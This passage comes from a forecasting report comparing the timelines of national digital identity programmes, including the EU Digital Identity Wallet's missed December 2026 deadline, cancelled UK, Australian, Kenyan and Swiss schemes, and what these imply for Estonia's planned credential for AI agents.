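| Median | 54 months (4.5 years) | 81 months (6.75 years) |

The median can be calculated even though Germany has not reached general use. Germany's wait is already longer than 81 months, so it will stay above the median however long it lasts. Calculating a mean would require guessing when Germany will reach general use.

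The first median also changes little when uncertainty about when governments committed themselves is taken into account. If Estonia's decision is dated to 1997 and India's to March 2006, Estonia's wait grows to between four and five years and India's to 55 months, which puts the median between 54 months and about five years. The second median is less reliable because it is simply Japan's value. The values on either side are 45 months for India and 120 for the United States, so a slightly different set of countries could easily give a median of four years or ten.

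Five cases leave a very wide margin of error. If they were random draws from all national identity systems, each would have an even chance of falling above the true median, and the chance that all five fell on the same side of it would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. A forecaster could then be about 94% confident that the true median lies between the shortest and longest of the five. For the time from decision to launch, that range is 20 months to about seven years. Leaving out one country moves the sample median to anywhere from 45 to 61 months.

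The five are also a selective sample of well-known systems that survived, so the medians exclude governments that abandoned their identity schemes or lost a vote on them.

The cases also differ in what they had to deliver. REAL ID is a standard for plastic cards, with no online login. India had to enrol more than a billion people, many of whom had no reliable documents. Estonia's agent code only requires a few residents who already have a personal code to request a second one, so it could launch faster than any of the five without contradicting their timelines. General use could still take as long as it did in Germany if few services accept the code.

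## The European Digital Identity Wallet, one deadline for 27 states

The five national systems compared so far started in different decades, and each government set its own dates. The European Digital Identity Wallet (EUDI Wallet) is closer to an experiment because one EU regulation obliges all 27 member states to offer the same kind of system by 24 December 2026. Some states already had identity apps with millions of users, while others had hardly begun. By 5 December, it was clear that most member states would miss the deadline.

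### What each state must provide

The wallet is a phone app that lets people store official documents and prove who they are. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) lists identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records among the documents it will hold. Nobody has to use it. Each state builds its own wallet, but according to the compliance firm GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, all must follow one technical standard, so an Estonian could use her wallet at a bank in Portugal.

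Besides providing the app, each state has to issue the verified identity data that go into it, register the relying parties that ask for those data, and have the wallet certified as secure. The regulation requires every state to provide at least one certified wallet (Mobile ID World, *ENISA Sets Security Bar for Europe's Mandatory Digital Wallet*).

Banks, insurers, phone companies and large online platforms do not have to accept the wallet until later, around November 2027 according to GDPR Local. A state can therefore meet its own deadline with a wallet that few businesses accept.

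### A clock that started before the rules were finished

The European Commission proposed the wallet in June 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional agreement in June 2023 and settled the text that November. The regulation entered into force on 20 May 2024, according to the European Commission.

The regulation left much of the technical detail to implementing acts, binding rules that the Commission adopts afterwards. States had 24 months from the day the first of these took effect, 24 December 2024. The Commission had adopted five acts by then. Four more followed, on registering and certifying wallets and relying parties, and later another eight, on trust services and the digital documents that a wallet holds. The Commission also kept releasing new versions of the Architecture and Reference Framework, the common design that developers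 work from.

A year before the deadline, the EU had still not issued all the acts, standards and certification requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026?*. Irene Hernandez, whose company Gataca tested a wallet with the Spanish Royal Mint, called the changing standards the main cause of potential delays. Governments were also still arguing with the Commission about the rules. Euractiv reported that most wanted to require relying parties to carry a certificate that lets users check whether a data request fits its stated purpose, but the Commission resisted.

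American states faced the same problem with REAL ID. The European states had more of the rules earlier, but the Commission was still working on the certification requirements on 2 December 2026, according to a Latvian official cited by Daily Baltic.

The pilots also ran late relative to the deadline. Four large ones, involving over 300 organisations from more than 20 states, ended in 2025. They tested opening bank accounts, registering SIM cards, collecting prescriptions and paying in shops. The coordinator of one, POTENTIAL, concluded that wallets can work across borders only if everyone applies the common standards rigorously (Luxembourg government, 2025). A second round began in autumn 2025. One of its two projects, APTITUDE, expects results only by 2027, according to IDENTT's *Is Europe ready for the EUDI Wallet?* (2025).

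Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* describes a test event in late 2025 that measured readiness more directly. Wallets from 11 member states took part. When developers tested their systems against one another, 74% of 570 tests succeeded, compared with 44% of 101 tests against the Commission's own reference software. Teams in the same room can adjust to each other's mistakes, which may explain part of the gap. The Commission concluded that only a limited number of states were likely to meet the deadline.

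### Why certification came last

Laboratories certify a wallet by testing the app against written security requirements. Before that can happen, the requirements must be written, the laboratories accredited and the app finished, largely in that order, so an early delay holds up the later steps. Developers can start work before the requirements are final, but they may have to rebuild whatever the final version rules out.

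ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took on the task of writing a common certification scheme in September 2024, according to Biometric Update's *ENISA to establish cybersecurity certification scheme for EU's digital ID wallets*. It published the *Draft candidate EUDIW Scheme v0.4.614 for Public Review* (2026) eighteen months later, on 31 March 2026, and took comments until the end of April. The agency wrote in the draft that in early 2026 no state had deployed or certified a wallet and the specification was still unfinished. It expected no standard or technical specification on security before the end of the year.

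The first wallets therefore need certificates under national schemes, which each state must set up. In December 2025 many of these schemes were incomplete, and so was the accreditation of the testing bodies. Even a finished scheme involves several procedures. Under ENISA's draft, the most critical hardware and software goes through one scheme and other software goes through different ones, and another laboratory may check that the wallet meets the specification.

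Germany's wallet, d-you, is the best-documented case. Leisegang (2026), in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“*, reported in September that the Federal Office for Information Security was still writing the guideline the wallet has to meet. The office planned to publish it at the end of December, days before the app's launch on 2 January 2027. The Commission had not settled all of its requirements, and the office apparently had doubts about the app's security. The office also said it could publish the guideline only once development was complete, so the developers were building the app without a final version to follow.

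Part of the unease concerns a design choice from October 2024. Germany's electronic identity card sends data over a secure channel, which assures the recipient that the data are genuine. The wallet uses signed data instead. The signature stays with the data, so anyone who later obtains a copy can also verify it, which makes leaked records more valuable. The company building the wallet was still looking for outside security specialists in early September, which security researcher Bianca Kastl compared to bringing engineers onto a moving train and asking them about the brakes.

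### Where the states stood

The best overview is *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker by the wallet vendor iGrant.io, last updated on 26 October. The latest information on France and Belgium comes from *EU Digital Identity Wallets as of February 2026* (2026), an overview by another vendor, eID Easy. Euronews's Greek edition reported on Greece in September. Biometric Update reported on the Netherlands, Malta and Bulgaria in December 2025, so the situation in those three countries may have changed since.

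| State | Position | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Launch expected in the first half of 2027; rules and procurement unfinished | December 2026 |
| Germany | Launch planned for 2 January 2027, with the digital identity card only | November 2026 |
| Denmark | App verifies age and identity but lacks the full wallet functions | October 2026 |
| Sweden | First version due in December 2026 on a test platform for organisations | October 2026 |
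| Austria | Existing app for digital documents, with an upgrade confirmed | October 2026 |
| Poland | Existing app with nearly 10 million users; European functions promised by the end of 2026 | September 2026 |
| Czechia | Closed pilot; full public version planned for early 2027 | September 2026 |
| Greece | Existing wallet, not yet adapted to EU standards | September 2026 |
| Italy | Wallet in public use; tracker status "live / pending" | August 2026 |
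| France, Belgium | Existing apps, with European functions still to be added | February 2026 |
| Netherlands | Unlikely to meet the deadline | December 2025 |
| Malta | Wallet expected, but without all functions | December 2025 |
| Bulgaria | No work begun on a state wallet | December 2025 |

Germany is on course to miss the deadline by nine days. On 23 November, IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026) still gave 2 January as the launch date, although the government had hinted in September that security risks could delay it. According to Reuters' *Wildberger* (2026), around 40 partners from business, research and government are to offer applications at launch, and the driving licence will come later.

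The Czech agency in charge had hoped to launch everything by the end of 2026. Its fallback was a trial without public access, followed by a certified public service in the first quarter of 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Czechia’s EUDI Wallet to go live in early 2027*. A state that does this could report a running system in December 2026 before its residents can use it.

The earliest warning came from the Netherlands. In a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, the government reported its IT advisers' conclusion that the programme would not deliver a fully working wallet system. The advisers also thought it paid too little attention to how citizens and businesses would benefit. The Netherlands had started building its wallet before the regulation was final, partly to influence it, so a late start does not explain these problems.

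Late certification rules explain only part of the delay. They held back the states that were otherwise ready, but the slower states also had problems of their own. Latvia was still drafting national rules and buying its system three weeks before the deadline, so it would have been late even with a finished certification scheme. Procurement put Czechia at risk of delay, and Bulgaria lacked a national law.

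### What counts as available

The European Commission's *Monitoring of EU-level recommendations 2025* (2026), a staff paper sent to the Council on 17 June 2026, assessed 42 recommendations and gave only the wallet its top rating, "significant progress". Three months later, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 states had delivered and the other 24 would miss the deadline. On 2 December, Latvian official Gatis Ozols expected practically no country to meet it.

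These judgements are compatible because they concern different things. The Commission's staff rated measures such as laws, funding, strategies and joint projects, and they were checking a recommendation that states keep developing uses for the wallet. All 27 states were building one, the pilots had finished, and certification rules were taking shape, so the rating is defensible as a measure of effort. The paper also says that full deployment would need further work. The rating is weak evidence about launch dates, and a reader who saw only the rating would have been badly misled about the December deadline.

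Ozols probably meant the full legal requirement, a certified wallet open to residents. Vendors often use a looser standard. In February 2026, for instance, eID Easy counted Germany among the countries with a live app, though the German wallet was not in the app stores in September. The company warned that a live app may not comply with the rules.

The share of states on time depends almost entirely on which test one applies:

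| Test | States that pass | Share of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Certified wallet, open to the public | None known | 0% |
| Wallet delivered, by Euronews's September count | 3 | 11% |
| Any state app that lets residents prove their identity or show official documents | At least 8 | At least 30% |
| National wallet in development | 27 | 100% |

The eight states in the third row are Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Poland. The true number is probably higher, since other states may have similar apps. The strict share will rise to 4% if one state obtains a certificate in the last weeks of December, or to 7% if two do.

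The second row is the most useful for comparison with other programmes, because a launch counts whether or not a laboratory has certified the system. The third row is too generous, because most of those apps began as national projects that were not required to work abroad.

Even a wallet that passes may do less than people were led to expect during the pilots. The Commission has asked the European Payments Council to draw up rules for authenticating payments. Mayo (2026), in *29. EUDIW hoists a red flag*, takes this as a sign that the wallet's scope may be shrinking. Access will also vary by state, since some plan to issue wallets from the age of 12 and others only to adults.

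The planned delays look modest as schedule ratios. The regulation the EU adopted in April 2024 required governments to build the wallet within about 32 months. The German date gives a ratio of 1.01, a Czech launch at the end of March 2027 gives 1.10, and a Latvian launch at the end of June gives 1.19. All three dates are plans, and Germany has kept close to its date partly by limiting its launch to a single document. A Latvian launch in June 2027 would come 73 months after the 2021 proposal, compared with a median of 54 months for the five national systems.

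### How the forecasts have done

People who predicted a general delay were right. In December 2025 Richard Esplin of the software company Dock Labs told Biometric Update that the deadline had always been a stretch, and that "availability" would mean different things in different countries. Interviewees in the same article thought twelve months could be enough for a production-ready wallet, which has proved too optimistic for most states. The identity firm Signicat projected 30 to 50 wallets across Europe by December 2026. With three delivered in September, reaching that range would have required exceptionally fast delivery in the autumn.

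Predictions of which states would be early did worse. ABI Research's *EU digital identity wallet* expected France, Estonia and the Scandinavian countries to be first because they had advanced identity systems, and Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania to lag. IDENTT also expected the Nordic and Baltic states to lead. Bulgaria has lagged, but Sweden will have only a test version in December and Latvia has slipped to 2027. About nine months before the deadline, Namirial, which sells identity services, made a better prediction. It judged Germany more likely to slip than France or Italy, despite Germany's technical sophistication, but still placed Sweden in a strong second tier.

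An advanced identity system may make the wallet less urgent. Swedes and Danes can already identify themselves online, so a new wallet adds less for them than for Germans. Italy moved early by adding the wallet to an app that people already had. According to Manaila and Tullis, 5.2 million Italians activated it within a month of its launch in December 2024.

An older forecast, ABI Research's *The European Commission’s Goal of EUDI Wallet Availability for 80% of Citizens*, cast doubt on whether the less advanced states could keep to the timetable, because the Scandinavian wallets had taken five to six years. Adding five to six years to the date of the 2021 proposal gives mid-2026 to mid-2027, which covers the German, Czech and Latvian plans. The match is partly luck, since counting from the 2024 regulation would give 2029 or 2030. Still, this rough estimate from a few earlier wallets was better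 than the legal deadline.

### How much 27 states add to the evidence

The wallet avoids the selection bias that affects hand-picked cases, because the regulation fixed the list of states before anyone knew how they would do. Bulgaria has no wallet, so nobody choosing comparable systems from memory would have included it. Every state also has the same promised date and broadly the same task, so differences between them come from national conditions. Comparing Italy with Bulgaria, for example, holds the European specification constant, unlike comparing Aadhaar with REAL ID.

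The class is much weaker as evidence of how often governments miss a deadline. All 27 were waiting for the same implementing acts and certification requirements, so one late document in Brussels could delay every one of them. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between the delays of any two states. If ρ were 0, the states would count as 27 independent cases. At 0.2 they would count as 27 / 6.2, or about four, and at 0.5 as 27 / 14, or about two.

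Estimating ρ requires several programmes with separate rules, so a single deadline is not enough. The shared wait suggests that ρ is well above zero, but Latvia, Czechia and Bulgaria also had national causes of delay, which suggests that it is well below one. A forecaster who counted the wallet as 27 separate failures would be far too confident. It is more reasonable to give it about the same weight as the national identity systems of two to four countries.

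The results are also incomplete. As of early December, about 32 months after the regulation, most states had not launched, and nobody yet knows whether they will need three more months or three more years. The median delay will be known only when the fourteenth state launches.

How well the wallet's record predicts the rollout of AI agent credentials depends on whether the EU or a national government writes the rules. A credential that let agents act in every EU country would need common specifications and certification, so all member states would have to wait for those, as they have for the wallet. Estonia's agent code can start under national law at a single Estonian service, so it will probably take less time to launch than the wallet's record would imply.

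## Identity programmes that were cancelled, rejected or replaced

The earlier medians come from five national systems that all survived, so they don't show how often government plans fail. Britain's record gives some indication. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) lists four cross-government identity schemes since 2001 and describes a fifth plan that ministers dropped in July 2026. Three of the five ended without reaching general use.

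Government Gateway, a sign-in service for citizens, companies and their accountants, is the oldest of these programmes and has lasted the longest. It opened in 2001, and 227 public services used it at its peak in 2011. Ministers kept trying to replace it or add to it.

### The identity cards

The UK's Labour government proposed a national identity card in a 2003 white paper, voluntary at first and compulsory later. A draft bill in April 2004 promised a roll-out in 2007–08 and cards for 80% of adults within five years, according to *National Identity Card*, a guide on Politics.co.uk. Parliament did not pass the bill before the 2005 election, but it passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006. Ordinary citizens could first buy a card on 30 November 2009, in Greater Manchester, about six years after the white paper.

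The British government issued about 13,200 identity cards before 11 May 2010, around 6,000 of them in Greater Manchester, a minister told Parliament (The Register, 2010). In March the home secretary had predicted 17 million.

The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had both opposed the UK's identity card scheme in their manifestos. They formed a government in May 2010 and scrapped the scheme in their first bill. The cards became void on 22 January 2011, and holders got no refund. Contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes holding the details of 15,000 people, according to a government news story, *ID card database destroyed*. The clean-up cost only £375,000 before final invoices, Green (2011) told Parliament in *National Identity Register and ID Card Cancellations*.

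The cost of the scheme itself is less certain. Damian Green, the immigration minister, had earlier told the Commons that £251 million was spent from April 2006 to March 2010, and £41 million before that on policy, legislation and the business case, for a total of £292 million, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2010). In the Lords, the government compared the £251 million with 12,000 chargeable cards, according to Hansard's *Identity Documents Bill Debate* (2010), which works out at about £21,000 a card. But according to Green, the £251 million also paid for new biometric passports and other programmes, so the true cost per card was lower.

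The government said cancellation avoided a further £835 million of planned spending. Its briefing on the bill, *Queen's Speech*, explains that the scheme was to recover those later costs through fees, so most of that saving went to people who would have had to buy cards. Taxpayers saved about £86 million over four years.

### GOV.UK Verify

The next scheme, GOV.UK Verify, let people choose a private company, such as Experian or the Post Office, to check their documents and credit history and give them a login for government websites. It had no card and no central register. A committee of ministers approved the strategy in March 2011, and public trials began 43 months later, in October 2014. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the unit that built Verify, declared it live in 2016.

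The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compared the programme's results with what had been promised. The later account and service totals in the table come from the Cabinet Office's *GOV.UK Verify Accounting Officer assessment* (2022).

| Measure | Promised | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019; almost 10 million accounts by September 2022 |
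| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 17 by March 2018; up to 27 later |
| Sign-up attempts that succeeded | 90% | 48% in February 2019 |
| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million (GDS's revised estimate) |
| Funding | Largely self-funding by March 2018 | Still dependent on central money |

In 2017, reviewers from the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which checks major government projects, called the platform an innovative technical success, but sign-ups were too low to deliver the promised benefits.

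Part of the reason was that departments did not have to use Verify. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), kept Government Gateway running alongside it, partly because Verify could not handle companies or agents acting for someone else, both of which the Government Digital Service had dropped from the programme's scope. Only 4% of HMRC's customers used Verify. An accountant filing for a client had to use Government Gateway, and a department that has to keep its old system for some users saves little by moving the rest. Estonia's October draft also left out companies.

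Prices were another problem. GDS paid providers about £22 for each new user verified to the standard level, plus a yearly fee while the account stayed active, and planned to charge departments £1.20 per user per year. At that rate, the charges for a user of one department's services would take 18 years to cover the sign-up payment alone. GDS expected the sign-up price to fall as more people joined, but it stayed above £20 because too few did. Most departments did not pay even the subsidised rate. Six bodies owed £2 million between them, and the agency that runs driving tests never received its invoices because the Cabinet Office had sent them to the wrong address.

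Many users also failed to reach the service they wanted. The National Audit Office separates verification, which confirms that a person is who they claim to be, from matching, which finds that person's record in a department's files. At the driver licensing agency in 2018, 38% of people who tried to sign up through Verify succeeded, and the details of 8.3% of those did not match the agency's records, so only about 35% got through both steps. Britain has no common personal code, which makes matching harder. The health service, tax authority and driver agency each use their own numbers, and one person can appear under several versions of a name. Estonia's agent code avoids this difficulty because each resident already has a single personal code that appears in all their records.

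GDS wrote five business cases for the programme, and each found that the benefits justified continuing. The programme also went through more than 20 reviews. In July 2018 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority called its prospects "very bleak" and advised closing it as quickly as practicable. In October 2018 the Cabinet Office announced that public funding would stop in March 2020 and the private providers would take over.

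They never did. Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, depended on Verify, although only 38% of its claimants could verify themselves online. The government extended Verify's funding during the pandemic, and the last service stopped using it on 30 March 2023, a Cabinet Office minister told Parliament (Burghart, 2023). Verify ran for more than four years after ministers decided to stop paying for it, and gained most of its accounts in that time.

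By March 2022 Verify had cost £233 million, or about £23 per account. The Cabinet Office estimated the benefits at £485 million. That estimate deserves little weight, because the National Audit Office could not reproduce GDS's earlier figures, and their largest item was money that departments supposedly saved by not building their own systems.

### GOV.UK One Login

GDS then built the replacement, One Login, itself. It lets people prove their identity once, usually by scanning a passport chip with a phone, and use the same account across government. Its sign-in function went live in October 2021, and the first service was due to use the full identity check from March 2022, according to Trendall's *Leader appointed and £4.1m allocated to retire GOV.UK Verify*.

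The government gave it £305 million for the three years to March 2025. In a letter to Parliament's spending watchdog, Alex Chisholm, the Cabinet Office's top official, put the benefits over the same period at no less than £723 million, about half of it from reduced fraud (Chisholm, 2022, *Response to queries raised in reference to Cabinet Office Accounting Officer Assessments*). He added that GDS had tested the case against possible setbacks, such as a one-year delay in delivery, and that no single change had made much difference.

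Biometric Update's *One Login 3 years from completion* reported that the date for One Login to cover all of central government had slipped by three years to March 2028, and that its estimated cost had risen to £329 million. It also reported that the government had set aside another £115 million for 2025–26.

One Login has attracted users faster than Verify did. Burghart (2023), in *Electronic Government*, counted 1.5 million users in November 2023, and by January 2026 more than 13 million people had used the system to reach over 120 services. At that pace, it would pass half of Britain's roughly 55 million adults in late 2028, about seven years after launch and close to the 81-month median for the five national systems. HMRC is moving new individual taxpayers to One Login, which could bring the date forward.

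Government Gateway, the system Verify was meant to replace, has outlived it, with 56 million active accounts and 435 million sign-ins in the year to March 2025. One reason is that plans for moving companies and accountants to One Login remain unclear, so the delegation problem that hurt Verify is still unsolved 15 years after the strategy that led to Verify.

### The digital ID announced in 2025

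In September 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a national digital ID, mainly to stop illegal working, with a launch planned by the end of the parliament in 2029. The government dropped its plan to make the ID mandatory in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK to launch spending delivery inquiry into national digital identity scheme*. In March the Cabinet Office's consultation paper *Making public services work for you with your digital identity* (2026) proposed a free, voluntary credential held in a phone wallet and built on One Login.

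Support for digital ID fell from 53% in November 2024 to 31% in September 2025, after the government announced its mandatory plan, according to a parliamentary committee's findings summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026). The committee blamed a rushed announcement without consultation, which it said had left the plan "doomed to fail" (quoted in Think Digital Partners, *Government warned digital ID fiasco damaged public trust*, 2026). A parliamentary petition against the scheme drew nearly three million signatures.

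Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister in July 2026, shelved the UK's digital ID scheme before taking office. A spokesperson said the time and money would go to needs such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). The new government linked the saving to a tax cut on household electricity. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) gives the projected cost as £1.8 billion over three years, but notes doubts about whether ministers had fully allocated the money. After ten months the scheme had got no further than consultation, so it can have spent only a small part of that sum.

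Burnham cancelled only the new credential. In late 2026, One Login, the phone wallet and a digital driving licence were still going ahead, and employers still had to check every new worker's right to work. Another parliamentary committee had warned in June, in a report that Beyond the Vote also summarises, that even a voluntary ID could not succeed without better digital infrastructure and more public trust.

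### Australia and Kenya

Australia's government announced its Access Card in April 2006 with a budget of about A$1.1 billion over four years. A single chip card would replace 17 health and welfare cards. Registration was to start in 2008, and from 2010 people would need the card to claim benefits. A Senate committee criticised the first bill in March 2007 for leaving out important safeguards, and the government withdrew the bill to rewrite it. Labor won the election that November and dropped the project, 19 months after the announcement and before anyone had received a card.

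In Kenya, an amendment that took effect in January 2019 created a central population database. That spring, officials took the fingerprints and details of more than 36 million people in about two months. Each person was to receive a single number, the Huduma Namba, and a card that would combine several existing documents.

In January 2020 Kenya's High Court barred the identity scheme from collecting DNA and GPS coordinates, and let it continue only if the state first put an adequate legal framework in place. The government began issuing cards late that year. In October 2021 the court ruled the roll-out unlawful because officials had not carried out the impact assessment required by Kenya's data protection act. Press reports put spending on the scheme at about 10 billion shillings, or roughly $90 million.

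William Ruto, who became president in 2022, replaced the scheme with another number and card, Maisha Namba. Its launch faced the same kind of lawsuit, and the High Court suspended it in December 2023 before letting it resume the following February. Like Aadhaar, Kenya's scheme moved fast by enrolling people before the legal questions were settled. Kenyan judges stopped it, while India's Supreme Court mostly upheld Aadhaar, which a billion people already used.

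### Switzerland's two laws

The Swiss parliament passed its first law on electronic identity in September 2019. Private companies would have issued the e-ID under state supervision. Opponents, including the digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft, forced a referendum, arguing that only the state should issue proof of identity. On 7 March 2021, 64% of voters rejected the law.

In December 2021 the government chose a different design, in which the state issues the e-ID and people keep it in an app on their phones. Parliament passed the new law in December 2024. It too went to a referendum, and voters approved it on 28 September 2025 with 50.4% in favour.

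The Swiss government aimed to launch its e-ID in summer 2026, and then at the end of the year. On 30 June it postponed the launch again without setting a new date. The Federal Office of Justice said it needed extra security measures because of recent developments in AI, according to ICTjournal's *L'e-ID arrivera plus tard que prévu à cause de l'IA* (2026). Many had already doubted the end-of-year date, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *E-ID verspätet sich auf unbekannten Zeitpunkt*.

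Politicians have since looked for a way to start sooner. SRF's *Soll man für die E-ID schon bald ins Passbüro gehen können?* reported pressure to let passport offices issue the e-ID, presumably because a faked face is less likely to fool a clerk who meets the applicant than an online check. By October, supporters were proposing a slimmed-down version as a first step, according to Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026).

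### What ended them

| Programme | Decision | Launch | End | Money | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK identity cards | 2003 | November 2009 | May 2010 | £292 million, including some passport work | Change of government |
| GOV.UK Verify | March 2011 | October 2014 | March 2023 | £233 million to March 2022 | Low use |
| UK digital ID | September 2025 | None | July 2026 | £1.8 billion projected, little of it spent | Change of prime minister |
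| Australia: Access Card | April 2006 | None | Late 2007 | A$1.1 billion budgeted | Change of government |
| Kenya: Huduma Namba | January 2019 | Late 2020 | October 2021 | About 10 billion shillings, by press reports | Court ruling |
| Switzerland: first e-ID | June 2018 (bill) | None | March 2021 | No comparable figure | Referendum |

All six programmes ended mainly because of an election, a court case, a referendum or a loss of users, rather than a technical failure. An engineer reviewing the project plans would have missed most of those risks. Technical failure does end some government IT projects, as it did the British benefits card in the 1990s.

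The labels simplify what happened. New governments rarely scrap popular programmes, and when they were cancelled, the British cards had fewer than 15,000 holders and the 2025 plan had lost its original purpose. A change of leader gave ministers the chance to drop programmes that were already in trouble. The timing still matters to forecasters because elections are scheduled in advance. Estonia's next parliamentary election is due in March 2027, and its agent code may not have launched by then.

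Four of the six programmes ended within three years of the decision. A forecast that treats cancellation as a competing outcome should therefore put much of the risk in the early years, when a government has spent little and few people would miss the system. By contrast, ministers found Verify hard to close once a large benefit relied on it.

### How often governments cancel identity programmes

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of cancelled identity programmes, and the counts for IT in general are old or weak. The best-known comes from the Standish Group, an American consultancy, which surveyed 365 IT managers in 1994 and reported that organisations cancelled 31% of projects before completion. In its later surveys, the share was about one in five. The firm has kept its data private, so outsiders cannot check how it chose its respondents or classified their answers. Richard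 Heeks, who studies IT in developing countries, estimated in 2003 that 35% of e-government projects there were total failures, meaning that governments never used them or abandoned them at once. His estimate is also rough, because he pooled case reports and surveys.

The British list is useful because the National Audit Office compiled it by type of scheme rather than by outcome. Three of its five programmes were cancelled (60%), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. The rate also depends on what counts as a programme. If One Login is a new version of Verify, two of four were cancelled (50%). If the 2025 plan also never became a programme, because it had no law and possibly no full budget, one of three was cancelled (33%).

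In every country, someone compiling such a list has to choose which programmes count as cancelled. Governments seldom announce failures. Burghart told Parliament that Verify had closed "as planned", which was true of the final plan, but an earlier plan had expected 25 million users. Replacing a programme with one under a new name can also obscure its end. Japan's My Number Card counts as a survivor in this report, but it replaced a resident card that the government had issued since 2003 and that only about one resident in twenty ever held. A longer list would include the earlier card as a cancellation.

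The denominator is even harder to establish. Cancelled schemes that reached Parliament leave debates and audits behind them, but a plan that a minister announced and then quietly dropped may leave only a press release. Missing such plans makes the rate too low, while finding cases by searching for scandals makes it too high. The table above would also overstate the rate, because every programme in it was chosen because it ended, so its six cases can't be used to calculate one.

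A programme's legal position also affects how likely it is to be cancelled. None of the 27 EU states is known to have cancelled its identity wallet, even where work had hardly begun. Because EU law requires the wallet, a government can deliver it late but cannot drop it as easily as a purely national scheme.

A reasonable estimate is that 20% to 50% of newly announced national identity programmes end before general use. The low end comes from the later general IT surveys and the high end from the British record, which probably overstates the risk elsewhere because Britain has an unusually long history of opposing identity cards. Estonia's agent code belongs nearer the low end because it is small, cheap and optional, and adds to a system that residents already use. But EU law does not require it, and a change of government could end it as easily as any of the other programmes.

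### Whether a cancelled attempt speeds up the next one

Successive British programmes seem at first to have launched faster each time. The identity cards took about six years from decision to launch, and Verify took 43 months. One Login's sign-in function opened in 2021, the year the National Audit Office gives as the programme's start.

But each programme also had a smaller task than the last. The cards needed new offices, fingerprint equipment and a national register. Verify needed contracts with private firms. One Login started as a login page and added identity checks later. Some of the speed came from reuse. The British state has kept roughly the same four levels of identity assurance since its first framework in 1999, and GDS says it applied lessons from Verify, including paying departments for part of the work of connecting to the new system.

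People with a Verify account had to enrol again, as Chisholm acknowledged, so its almost ten million sign-ups did not count towards general use of One Login. Some services that had left Government Gateway while GDS was building Verify also had to move a second time. In the 23 years since the 2003 white paper, Britain has launched three programmes but has not got half its adults onto a new identity scheme for the whole of government. NHS Login, the health service's own sign-in for patients, is a narrower system but did better, with more than 45 million people registered by June 2026, according to the National Audit Office. It does not connect to One Login.

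Switzerland saved less time on its second attempt. Parliament took about 16 months to pass the first bill and 13 to pass the second. The state then had to build what private firms would have supplied under the first law. The e-ID has not launched five years after the government chose its new design. That wait already exceeds the 54-month median for the five national systems. Kenya moved faster the second time. Maisha cards followed within about a year of the new president's decision to replace Huduma, though Kenya could draw on an existing national ID system.

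A failed programme can leave behind a legal framework, standards and experienced staff that make the next one faster to build. It can also reduce public goodwill, as the fall from 53% to 31% in Britain suggests, and make the next government cautious. An earlier failure justifies a shorter forecast only if the new programme reuses specific parts of the old one.

### When cancelling was the right decision

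Several of these decisions probably left the public better off. The Home Office expected identity cards to cost £4,995 million over ten years, according to IT Pro's *Home Office releases ID cards report*. The government cancelled them after spending £292 million, which avoided most of that cost. Researchers at the London School of Economics had argued that the plans were unsafe, ineffective and costly, according to REF's *Costly, problematic proposals for identity cards scrapped*. In its own account, LSE cites a saving of up to £20 billion. Universities write such accounts to win research funding, so this is best read as an upper estimate, but the argument for cancelling also holds at the Home Office's figure.

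The mistake with Verify was waiting too long to close it. The National Audit Office found it difficult to conclude that the repeated decisions to continue were justified, and the Public Accounts Committee found in *Government flagship digital identification system failing its users* that GDS had missed all its original targets. Closing Verify earlier would have saved money, provided that Universal Credit claimants had another way to prove their identity.

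Kenya's judges objected to collecting the population's biometrics before assessing the risks, a practice that the data protection rules they enforced were meant to prevent. They did not object to a national identity system as such.

The case against cancelling is strongest for Britain's 2025 plan. People in Britain still prove who they are with passports, driving licences and utility bills, and the committee that criticised the announcement thought digital ID could improve public services. The scheme would have used systems the government was building anyway. By the time Burnham scrapped it, the government had already met the critics' main objection by making it voluntary.

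Switzerland replaced the e-ID scheme that voters rejected with a different one. In September 2026 Digitale Gesellschaft, which had helped to defeat the first law, urged the government in *Jetzt E-ID sicher einführen statt weiter warten* (2026) to stop delaying the second and introduce a secure, state-issued e-ID now. The referendum set the Swiss e-ID back by at least five years and led to a design that opponents of the first one support.

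## Registers for drones, phone calls, medical devices and companies

AI agents are software, mostly supplied by firms, so systems that identify machines, messages and companies may be a closer guide to an agent register than national identity schemes, which enrol people. Four such systems have a long enough record to trace from decision to daily use: remote identification of drones, authentication of phone calls, the EU's medical device database and the US register of company owners. A fifth, a global code for companies, matters because its operator now wants to use it for agents.

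### Drones that broadcast a number

Most American drone owners must register with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* calls Remote ID a "digital license plate". The drone broadcasts an ID number, its location and its altitude while it flies. People nearby can use the signal to locate the drone and its operator, but only the authorities can match the number to a name in the FAA's register. An owner can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a broadcast module to an older one, or fly at an FAA-approved site for drones without it.

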